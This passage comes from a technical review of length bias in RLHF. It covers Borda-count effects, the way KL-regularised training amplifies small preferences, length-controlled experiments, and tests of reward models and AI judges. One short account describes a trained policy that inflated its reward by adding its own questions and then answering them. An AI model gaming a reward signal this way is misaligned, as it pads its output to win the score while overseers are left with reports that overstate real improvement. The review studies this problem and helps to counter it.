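of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model fits this with a score gap of log(0.58/0.42) ≈ 0.323 in favour of the long answer. Nobody in the example has that preference. Fitted separately, each group would have a gap of log 9 ≈ 2.197, in opposite directions. The gap would also be 0.323 if every user leaned slightly towards the long answer and chose it 58% of the time, and the reward model could not tell the difference.

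Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is choosing or what they want the answer for. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited comparisons of random pairs ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. The Borda count of an answer *a* is its average chance of winning against the answers in the set 𝒜:

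$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}P(a\succ b)$$

With two answers, the one that wins more often gets the higher score. With three or more, the result can be surprising. Suppose 60% of users rank a 50-word answer first, a 150-word answer second and a 350-word answer last. The other 40% rank the 150-word answer first, the 350-word answer second and the 50-word answer last. Users always choose the answer they rank higher.

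| Answer | Wins against 50 words | Wins against 150 words | Wins against 350 words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 150 words | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| 350 words | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers the 50-word answer to each of the other two, but the reward model gives the 150-word answer the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda counting. The majority's choice can lose depending on which other answers the developers included. Without the 350-word answer, the 50-word one would win.

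Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer 350 words to 150, the 150-word answer's average would fall to 40% and their favourite would come first.

The scores also may not reflect how much is at stake for a minority that wants short answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot with mostly high-income users. These users would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which harms poorer students far more than it benefits the others. Someone who struggles to read long texts could be in a similar position to the poorer students. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of each answer from such comparisons, even with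 unlimited data.

Random inconsistency distorts the fitted scores less than a preference for brevity does. If the inconsistency is independent and affects every answer in the same way, the scores normally still rank answers by their average value. A preference for brevity counts against all long answers.

Distributional preference learning, their proposed remedy, predicts a range of scores for each answer, as Zhang and colleagues' distributional reward models later did. It also estimates how much of the variation in scores the text explains, so it can detect that something is missing from the data. They tried it on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness pairs and 77% for the harmlessness pairs, but only 53% when they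 combined the two without labelling which was which.

### How training amplifies a small difference

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective from the first section is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

To find the best policy, multiply the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(*r*/β), and divide by the total *Z* so that the probabilities add up to 1:

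$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. For two answers, *Z* cancels and leaves the odds:

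$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{long})}{\pi^*(\text{short})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{long})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{short})}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(\text{long})-r(\text{short})}{\beta}\right)$$

In the example, the score gap is 0.323. If β = 0.05 and the starting model writes each answer half the time, the trained policy's odds of writing the long answer are exp(0.323/0.05), or about 636 to 1. The policy therefore writes the long answer about 99.8% of the time, although people chose it in only 58% of comparisons. The penalty is too weak to prevent this, because moving from 50% to 99.8% raises the average reward by about 0.16 points and the penalty by only about 0.03.

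*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same result in terms of people's choices. Training raises the odds of those choices to the power 1/β, here the 20th power. According to the paper, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. In theory DPO has the same optimum, though its training objective also has its own length effects.

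The effect can occur even when users are less divided than in the example. Few users in the preference study described earlier preferred shorter answers. If the score gap between two answers equalled that study's average weight on length (0.39), the policy would write the longer one more than 99.9% of the time.

Real policies choose among a vast number of possible answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result that covers this case. They studied models' tendency to agree with users, but the theorem applies to any bounded property *g* of an answer, including its length:

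$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

Average length therefore increases exactly when longer answers from the starting model tend to have higher values of exp(*r*/β). When optimisation is weak, this roughly means that longer answers tend to have higher rewards, but when it is strong, a few answers with exceptionally high rewards can determine the result. Suppose every short answer scores 0, while 90% of long answers score −0.1 and 10% score 0.5. Long answers average −0.04, slightly worse than short ones. But if the starting model writes short and long answers equally often and β = 0.05, the optimised policy would write a long answer more than 99.9% of the time.

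Shapira and colleagues prove a similar theorem for best-of-N, which chooses among sampled answers using only the reward model's ranking. In the two-answer example, best-of-N returns the short answer only if all N samples are short. With nine samples, it returns the long answer 99.8% of the time, however small the score gap.

### When the conclusion changes

A larger β weakens the amplification. The table continues the 60/40 example and shows how often users would choose the answer they got over the other one.

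| β | Policy writes the long answer | Users who like long answers | Users who like short answers | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 96.2% | 87% | 13% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 65.6% | 62% | 38% | 52% |
| 1 | 58.0% | 56% | 44% | 51% |

At β = 1 the policy reproduces people's average choice. This treats the two groups more equally, but users are less satisfied overall, because the policy has no information about who is asking and gives many people the wrong length. A larger β also limits improvements unrelated to length. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that as β approaches zero, the policy gives only the highest-scoring of the answers the starting model could produce. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the result as ignoring minority preferences.

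The starting model also matters. If it wrote the long answer only 1% of the time, the policy with β = 0.05 would write it about 87% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) stresses that the policy inherits the starting model's biases, and that an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. These results describe the ideal optimum, which actual training only approximates.

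Amplification can be the right outcome if the longer answer is better. If the longer answer contains a step that everyone needs, but people choose it only 58% of the time because they often overlook that step, then always writing the longer answer is correct. Slocum and colleagues similarly note that when disagreement comes from random error, favouring the majority's choice cancels out mistakes, as a vote would. They cite a disagreement rate of 37% between annotators in Anthropic's dataset, much of which may be noise. Removing length from the reward can backfire for the same reason, as it did in the corrections that *Reward Bias Substitution* describes.

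Even when extra length improves an answer, it may help only up to a point. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a reward that peaks at a certain level of conciseness, which is higher for summaries than for creative writing. A reward model that learned these peaks would push the policy towards a suitable length for each task, but one that learned only that longer is better would push the policy past that length.

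The result changes most when prompts reveal which length the user prefers. If the two groups in the example always phrased their requests differently, the reward model could learn a separate reward gap of 2.197 for each group. The policy would then give nearly everyone the length they like, and users would choose the answer they got 90% of the time instead of 58%. A weak clue helps much less. If 52% of the people who phrase a request a certain way like long answers, the policy will still write a long answer about 78% of the time.

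Relying on such clues can mislead a reward model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask about niche topics and also prefer detailed answers. A reward model trained on their choices may associate the topic with a preference for detail, and then favour equally detailed answers for a patient who asks about it. They tested a similar situation with helpfulness and harmlessness, and told the reward models which of the two each user cared about. When each type of prompt in training came only from users with the same goal, accuracy on pairs that broke this pattern was just under 55%, close to guessing. Accuracy improved when the training data included users with different goals for the same type of prompt.

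## Training experiments that separate length from other gains

In theory, a small preference for length is enough to make a policy write long answers nearly every time. To find out how much of the benefit of RLHF came from length in practice, Singhal and colleagues trained models in 2023 and compared their answers before and after. They used Llama-7B, a small open model, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. They repeated the experiment with three sets of preference data:

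- WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from technical StackExchange forums, and treats the answer with more upvotes as the preferred one.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of replies in conversations. A language model wrote both replies, one of them from a prompt that asked for an unhelpful reply.

AlpacaFarm's 12 simulated annotators, which are built on OpenAI models, preferred the trained model to the starting model in 58% of comparisons on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. But the trained models also wrote longer answers.

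### Reward gains at equal length

Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide. Within each band *b*, they subtracted the starting model's average reward from the trained model's, and then averaged these differences over all the bands:

$$\text{non-length reward gain}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\Big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{trained}}-\bar r_b^{\,\text{start}}\Big)$$

Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in the band from both models, and *n* is the total number.

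Training on WebGPT raised the average reward by 0.82, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so only about 2% of the improvement came without a change in length. Suppose, with invented scores, that answers of 80 to 100 tokens average −0.50 before training and −0.48 after, and that answers of 220 to 240 tokens average 0.30 before and 0.32 after. If the model writes nearly all its answers in the shorter band before training and in the longer one after, its average reward rises from about −0.50 to about 0.32, even though the average within each band rises by only 0.02.

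| Dataset | Average tokens before and after | Total reward gain | Gain within length bands | Share within bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

Stack may differ because its starting answers were already close to the length limit, so training could not make them much longer. Features other than length may also matter more for technical answers.

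The WebGPT figure is uncertain because the two models' answers barely overlapped in length, so few length bands contained many answers from both. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens. The total gain was only 0.20, and 15% of it came from within the bands.

When added content makes an answer longer, the method also attributes any reward for that content to length. For example, if the trained model adds a useful step, the answer moves to a longer band and the extra reward counts as a length effect. The 2% is therefore the share of the reward gain that did not require longer answers, and the share that reflects real improvement could be larger.

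### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything about an answer except its length:

$$r(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The target *L* was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For WebGPT, an answer of 156 tokens scores 1, and answers of 78 or 234 tokens score 0.5. The table shows how often the judges preferred each policy to the starting model, with average lengths in brackets.

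| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. A preference for longer answers among the judges can't fully explain this result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight samples won only about half the time, even though it was longer than the typical answer from the length-trained policy.

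Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the difference. A policy can reach a target length by repeating itself or rambling, but the penalty for such text is high because the starting model is unlikely to write it. The penalty is lower for the fuller, more descriptive answers that the starting model already writes sometimes. The results without the penalty support this explanation, since half of the improvement disappeared on WebGPT and nearly all of it on RLCD, even though the answers became longer. On Stack all four methods did about equally well, so the penalty seems to have mattered little there.

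On WebGPT, the length-only policy added 18 tokens to the average answer and had a win rate of 56%, while the policy trained on the learned reward added 130 tokens and had a win rate of 58%. Even if these judges did favour length, most of the extra text that the reward model encouraged did very little to raise the win rate.

Similar win rates don't prove that the learned reward model measured only length, because two policies can win equally often for different reasons. *BLEUBERI* (2025) reported a similar result with BLEU, a simple score that counts the word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. Policies trained on BLEU matched policies trained with a reward model in both human and automatic evaluations. BLEU is a richer signal than length because it uses the content of the reference. But both results suggest that a crude reward can bring out abilities the starting model already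 has, and that beating the starting model is a weak test of a reward model.

### Restraining length during reinforcement learning

Singhal and colleagues tried four ways to stop PPO from lengthening answers. They tripled the KL penalty. They rescaled the reward by its running average and standard deviation, which others had done to stabilise training. They replaced overlong answers with random others from the same batch, so that no update would encourage the overlong ones. They also added a reward term that falls as the answer gets longer. The percentages below are win rates against standard PPO, so 50% means equally good.

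| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Starting model | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Rescaled reward | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |
| Long answers replaced | 127 tokens, 48% | Reward did not rise | Reward did not rise |
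| Penalty on length | Reward did not rise | Reward did not rise | 72 tokens, 44% |

The best result was on WebGPT, where rescaling the reward made answers 44% shorter than those from standard PPO and lowered the win rate by only one point. On RLCD, judges rated the answers clearly worse after every change. All the successful runs still produced longer answers than the starting model and earned less reward than standard PPO. With the two strictest changes, replacing long answers and penalising length, the reward did not rise in four of the six runs. This suggests that the policy lacked easy ways to earn reward without writing more.

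### Changing the preference data

These failures suggest a problem in the reward models themselves. Among eight answers sampled for the same prompt, Singhal and colleagues found an average correlation between length and reward of 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The preference data favored length much less strongly. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Liu and colleagues later found that the chosen answer was longer in about 60% of pairs in their own training data.

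The simplest remedy is to balance the data by discarding pairs until, for each difference in length, the longer answer is chosen as often as the shorter one. For example, the chosen answer would be 20 tokens longer in as many pairs as it is 20 tokens shorter. Singhal and colleagues also tried adding mismatched pairs, in which a rejected answer to the right prompt is labeled as better than a good answer to a different prompt. In a third version, they kept only about half of the pairs, those on which an earlier reward model had low confidence. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs and the correlation between its scores and length.

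| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but left the reward model with an accuracy of 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Some loss of accuracy was likely because length helps predict the labels, but a result this low means the model had learned almost nothing else.

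Balancing worked much better on Stack. The reward model became less accurate, but the policy trained on it beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. Its answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 for standard PPO and 203 for the starting model. If the judges favoured length, the true improvement may be larger. This is the study's clearest example of RLHF improving answers without lengthening them.

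Neither remedy worked on every dataset. Balancing hardly reduced the correlation on RLCD, and the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons with standard PPO. Adding mismatched pairs gave a win rate of 58% on Stack with no change in length, and 49% on WebGPT with answers of 139 tokens. On RLCD, it made answers longer and worse. Training on low-confidence pairs never beat standard PPO.

### Where the reward models were confident

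To see why length had so much influence, Singhal and colleagues trained the reward models for five passes through the data. After each pass except the first, they recorded how much higher the model scored the chosen answer than the rejected one. They averaged these gaps to measure the model's confidence on each pair, grouped pairs with similar confidence, and checked how often the length heuristic was right in each group.

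The models' predictions had low confidence on most pairs. Their confident predictions, right or wrong, usually favoured the longer answer, though choosing the longer answer was right only 56% to 63% of the time overall. The pattern was strongest on WebGPT, which also had the smallest reward gain within length bands.

Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small number of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, dominate training. The pattern is good evidence that the models relied on length, but weaker evidence for their explanation, because any model that relies on length will be most confident where the lengths differ. Removing the easy pairs didn't solve the problem, and on RLCD it left the model even less confident about the remaining pairs.

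Another experiment helps rule out PPO as the cause of the longer answers. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, where a short refusal is often the preferred answer. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO with this reward model did not make answers longer.

### Human raters and larger models

The main experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and limited answers to 256 tokens. Singhal and colleagues warn that their simulated judges may be biased towards longer answers. They tried a 13-billion-parameter reward model, which was only slightly more accurate, but did not train a larger policy.

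Human raters still preferred a model trained with RLHF after an adjustment for length. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and, like Stiennon and colleagues, used a logistic regression to estimate its win rate over the starting model at equal length. For summaries, the adjustment lowered the win rate from 73% to 61%, removing about half of the trained model's lead over 50%. For helpful dialogue, the win rate fell only from 64% to 61%. The adjustment assumes that the regression captures how length affects people's choices, and it also removes credit for useful content in longer answers.

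*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song et al., 2024) compared Tülu 2 models before and after DPO at three sizes. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against reference answers, first of any length and then in the same 200-word band as the answer.

| Model size | Gain in win rate, ordinary references | Gain, references of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.73 points | 3.20 points |
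| 13 billion | 6.47 points | 5.10 points |
| 70 billion | 8.33 points | 6.96 points |

The gain at similar length was 68% of the ordinary gain for the smallest model and 84% for the largest. Length may therefore explain less of the improvement in larger models. But DPO added about 80 words to the average answer, and the length bands were wide enough that many answers could have grown by that much without leaving their band.

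*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) also found that reinforcement learning made a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's answers significantly longer. The model still scored well on a benchmark that adjusts for length, which the paper presents as a sign that the extra text was meaningful. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), which tested policies with 9 to 200 billion parameters, GRPO lengthened answers markedly more than PPO did but performed about as well.

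### Newer reward models

The strongest evidence that RLHF can now improve answers without making them longer comes from Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They trained two Qwen3 models, with hidden reasoning switched off, using GRPO and a recent 8-billion-parameter reward model. In a second version, they multiplied each answer's reward by

$$\frac{1}{1+0.33\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

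where ℓ is the answer's length and ℓ̄ is the average for that prompt. An answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60%. Li and colleagues tested the models on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks that use AI judges.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 (1,139 tokens) | 40.1 (737 tokens) |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
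| Qwen3-4B | GRPO with rescaled reward | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO with rescaled reward | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of the 8B model's answers on Arena-Hard and raised its score by 13.4 points. With the rescaled reward, the score rose by 15.6 points while the average answer grew by only seven tokens, so a judge's preference for length can hardly explain the gain. The reward model still favoured length, since plain GRPO inflated the answers, but it also contained enough other information to improve answers with almost no added length. The experiment also differs from the 2023 one in its starting models, data and algorithm, so the better result may not be due to the reward model alone.

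Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, cut response length well below its starting point by giving a brevity bonus only to answers that already scored above average for their prompt. Compared with training on the reward alone, this used about 32% fewer tokens and achieved 102% of the average improvement for Qwen3-4B and 98% for the larger GLM-4.7-Flash. The rescaling formula from Li and colleagues achieved only 70% to 76% at a similar length, so strong compression can reduce quality if the method is poorly suited to it.

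Token counts in this study include hidden reasoning, so they don't show how much shorter the visible answers became. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), for example, describes an RLHF run in which most of the added length was in the reasoning, even though the reward model was given only the final answer.

Before Weng and colleagues added length control, training on the reward raised GLM-4.7-Flash's creative writing score from 47.5 to 80.6 but lowered its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 53.0 to 40.1. Even gains that don't depend on length may come from other features that AI judges favor.

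*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites the 2023 experiments for the claim that "length explains most of the apparent gain" in chat RLHF. This claim fits the WebGPT and RLCD results, but not the Stack results or the newer Qwen3 ones. Nobody appears to have repeated the length-only experiment on a larger model, so it is unclear whether a reward based only on length could still match a modern reward model.

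Developers still have to restrain length. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), an industry team trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a reward model's score alone. The model learned to add its own questions to its answers and then answer them. The team fixed this with a length penalty and a KL penalty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes subtracting a penalty proportional to the length of the final answer, because the reward model preferred longer responses.

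## Tests of length bias in current reward models, AI judges and rubrics

Recent reward models still tend to score longer answers higher, but in one controlled test they scored padded answers lower. The amount of length bias a study finds therefore depends heavily on its method. Some researchers correlate scores with length across ordinary model answers, while others change an answer's length and try to keep its content the same.

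### Correlations and controlled rewrites

A correlation between length and score is easy to compute and covers the kinds of answers that policies produce, but it can't separate the effect of length from the effects of other qualities that vary with it. In one example, Lin's *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), two AI models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations then graded all the answers, using whatever official answers and marking criteria were available. Within a question, the median rank correlation between length and score was 0.60 to 0.74 for every grader. Yet one model's answers averaged about 520 characters and the other's about 230, and their average marks were almost identical (0.868 and 0.875 out of 1). Lin concludes that the graders rewarded answers for covering more of the marking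 criteria, which also makes them longer. The similar averages don't quite rule out length bias, because a bonus for length could have made up for slightly worse content in the longer answers.

The correlation between length and score across all prompts can also differ from the correlation among answers to one prompt, because prompts that need long answers may get high scores for unrelated reasons. The correlation within prompts matters more for best-of-N and GRPO, which compare answers to the same prompt.

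Controlled rewrites avoid these problems but can change more than length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each answer to be longer, then rewrite the result to remove the extra length. They compared the two rewrites so that any quirks of the model's writing would affect both. But in their printed example, a one-sentence answer about exercise gains the advice to do it for at least 30 minutes a day, which some readers would find useful. *BabelJudge* (2026) avoids adding content by repeating sentences from the answer, which makes it longer and strictly worse. However, a policy in training can also add plausible explanations, which a scorer that penalises repetition might still reward.

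### Five reward models under both tests

*One Bias After Another* applied both designs to the same five reward models. Four are recent, three from Skywork's V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI. Their developers curated the training data to avoid rewarding length. The fifth, an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, was trained without such curation.

The controlled test, described in the first section, compares correct, padded and incorrect answers. Llama 3.1 8B solved each grade-school maths problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect answer. They then asked the same model to pad the correct answer with more explanation and context. Without length bias, the original and padded answers should beat the incorrect answer equally often. The table compares these results with correlations on ordinary answers to other prompts.

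| Reward model | Correct answer wins, original length | Correct answer wins, padded | Correlation with length, all RewardBench2 answers | Correlation with length, same AlpacaEval prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
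| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |

The DeBERTa model couldn't tell correct answers from incorrect ones at ordinary length, but usually picked the correct answer once it was much longer. Padding the correct answer made the four recent models choose it 7.5 to 25 points less often, and the Allen Institute model did little better than guessing. The paper interprets this as overcorrection, in which efforts to remove a preference for long answers left the models too likely to choose a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one. But if the padding introduced mistakes, the models may have been right to score some of the padded answers lower.

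On ordinary answers from the RewardBench2 benchmark, all four recent models still gave higher scores to longer answers. This is compatible with a penalty for padding, since longer answers often contain more useful content. Differences between prompts also inflate the correlation between length and score. Across 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, the average magnitude of the correlation for the five models was 0.32 when the researchers pooled all the prompts, but 0.10 within prompts.

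### Removing a length direction

The same paper tests a correction that requires no retraining. A reward model converts each answer into a vector of activations, *h*, from which its final layer computes the score. The researchers took the average vector for padded correct answers, subtracted the average for the concise versions, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, *p*, along which padding tends to move the activations. They then removed that component from each new answer's vector before the final layer:

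$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

For the DeBERTa model, the advantage of padded answers fell from 34.2 points to 0.8. Its accuracy was then about 46% for both versions, because removing a bias doesn't make a model better at identifying correct maths. The penalty for padding fell from 25.0 points to 6.4 for the Allen Institute model, from 12–14 points to about 3 for the two Qwen-based models, and only from 7.5 to 5.5 for the Skywork Llama model. For all four recent models, accuracy on answers of ordinary length stayed within a point of its earlier level.

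One direction in the models' activations captured most, but not all, of the difference between padded and concise answers. After the researchers removed it, a simple classifier trained to distinguish the two kinds of answer scored 0.51 (0.5 is chance) on the Allen Institute model's activations and 0.77 on the smallest Skywork model's.

The correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. It also raised the correlation between reward and length for the Allen Institute model, from 0.37 to 0.44, because it removed a penalty on long answers. Someone who looked only at that correlation would conclude that the correction had made length bias worse.

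The researchers also tested whether the method improves best-of-N selection. For AlpacaEval, they built new directions from the longest and shortest answers to 293 prompts, then had each reward model choose among 64 answers to each of 512 other prompts. The average size of the correlation between score and length within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In comparisons adjusted for length, an AI judge favoured the corrected model's choices for four of the five reward models, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%. For the fifth, the Allen Institute's model, the win rate was 46.2%. An alternative method, which adjusts scores for the overall trend with length, nearly eliminated the pooled correlation but left the correlation within prompts at 0.12.

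On maths problems, average best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model, since no recent model changed by more than 0.2 points. The recent models' scores already hardly correlated with length among answers to the same problem. The penalty seen with deliberately padded answers therefore seems to matter little when choosing among ordinary answers from one small model.

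### Where reward models and people disagree

A reward model's preference for long answers may reflect human preferences. To check this, Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments on each of 100 response pairs per feature, for five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork data, and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

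The models preferred the more verbose answer in 60.1% of pairs and the answer with a list in 89.5%, but the stronger preference was closer to human taste. The reward models conflicted with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, because people liked lists too. Length produced substantial disagreement, and it was one of the two features on which the AI judges differed most from people. The conflict rate was over 50% for jargon and vagueness, and averaged 39.4% across the five features.

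The researchers also correlated the amount of each feature with people's choices and with the reward models' choices. The average correlation across all five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. They then retrained the reward models with extra pairs in which the originally chosen answer was preferred to an exaggerated version of the rejected one. This lowered the average conflict with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, but conflict fell by only 3.4 points for length and rose for lists and flattery.

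Such preferences can come from very little data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed all examples with a given kind of formatting from a dataset of at most 71,600 pairs. They then added a few pairs of answers that differed only in that formatting, with the formatted answer marked as preferred.

| Share of added pairs | Reward model prefers the list | Reward model prefers bold text |
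|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

About 100 pairs were enough to make the reward model choose the list 71.5% of the time. Policies trained with DPO on data labelled by biased reward models used more of the formatting those models favoured.

This experiment tested formatting, and a length bias might be harder to instil. The added pairs isolated one formatting feature perfectly, and nothing in the rest of the data contradicted them. But nearly every ordinary pair differs in length, so a hundred slanted pairs would compete with thousands of others.

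### AI judges

Early AI judges clearly preferred longer answers. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 compare answers that one small model wrote to three creative writing prompts. When the answers differed greatly in length, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer one. The longer answers might have been better, so the paper also compared GPT-4's choices with human choices in Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer answer, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. On a measure where 0 means equal agreement in both cases, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

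Noise in the human labels could explain part of that gap. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, people pick the better answer 75% of the time, and a judge always picks it. The judge will agree with people on 82% of the pairs where they chose the longer answer, but on only 67% of those where they chose the shorter one. This is a gap of 0.15 with no length bias, so GPT-4's score probably overstates its bias, but noise alone doesn't seem to explain all of it.

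Two measurements from 2026 disagree about how much of the preference remains. In the expansion test from *Judging the Judges*, the longer answer in each of 50 pairs was about 2.8 times as long as the shorter one, and the correct verdict was a tie. The study subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one:

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
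| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error could be as large as 0.28, so only the results for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly different from zero. In the truncation test of 25 pairs, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude therefore seem able to favor complete answers without favoring expanded ones. Formatting influenced most of the judges more than length did. All except GPT-4o and Llama showed a preference of at least 0.68 for markdown over plain prose with the same content.

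Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that length had almost no effect on AI judges' verdicts. They tested 21 judges, including the Llama and Gemini models above, on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, which includes expert human judgments. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge.

This near-zero correlation is hard to interpret as an absence of bias, because an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation if the longer answers in MT-Bench are better on average. It could mean that longer answers weren't better there, or that the measure missed part of the effect. Norman and colleagues limit their conclusion to the one comparison prompt they used. The controlled pairs are better evidence of how a judge such as Gemini 2.5 Pro treats expanded answers, although there are few of them and some readers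 may have valued the added text.

### Rubrics that reward adding content

Developers increasingly replace a single overall score with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. An AI verifier marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of points earned. Even if no criterion mentions length, this method can still favor longer answers, because they have more chances to satisfy each criterion.

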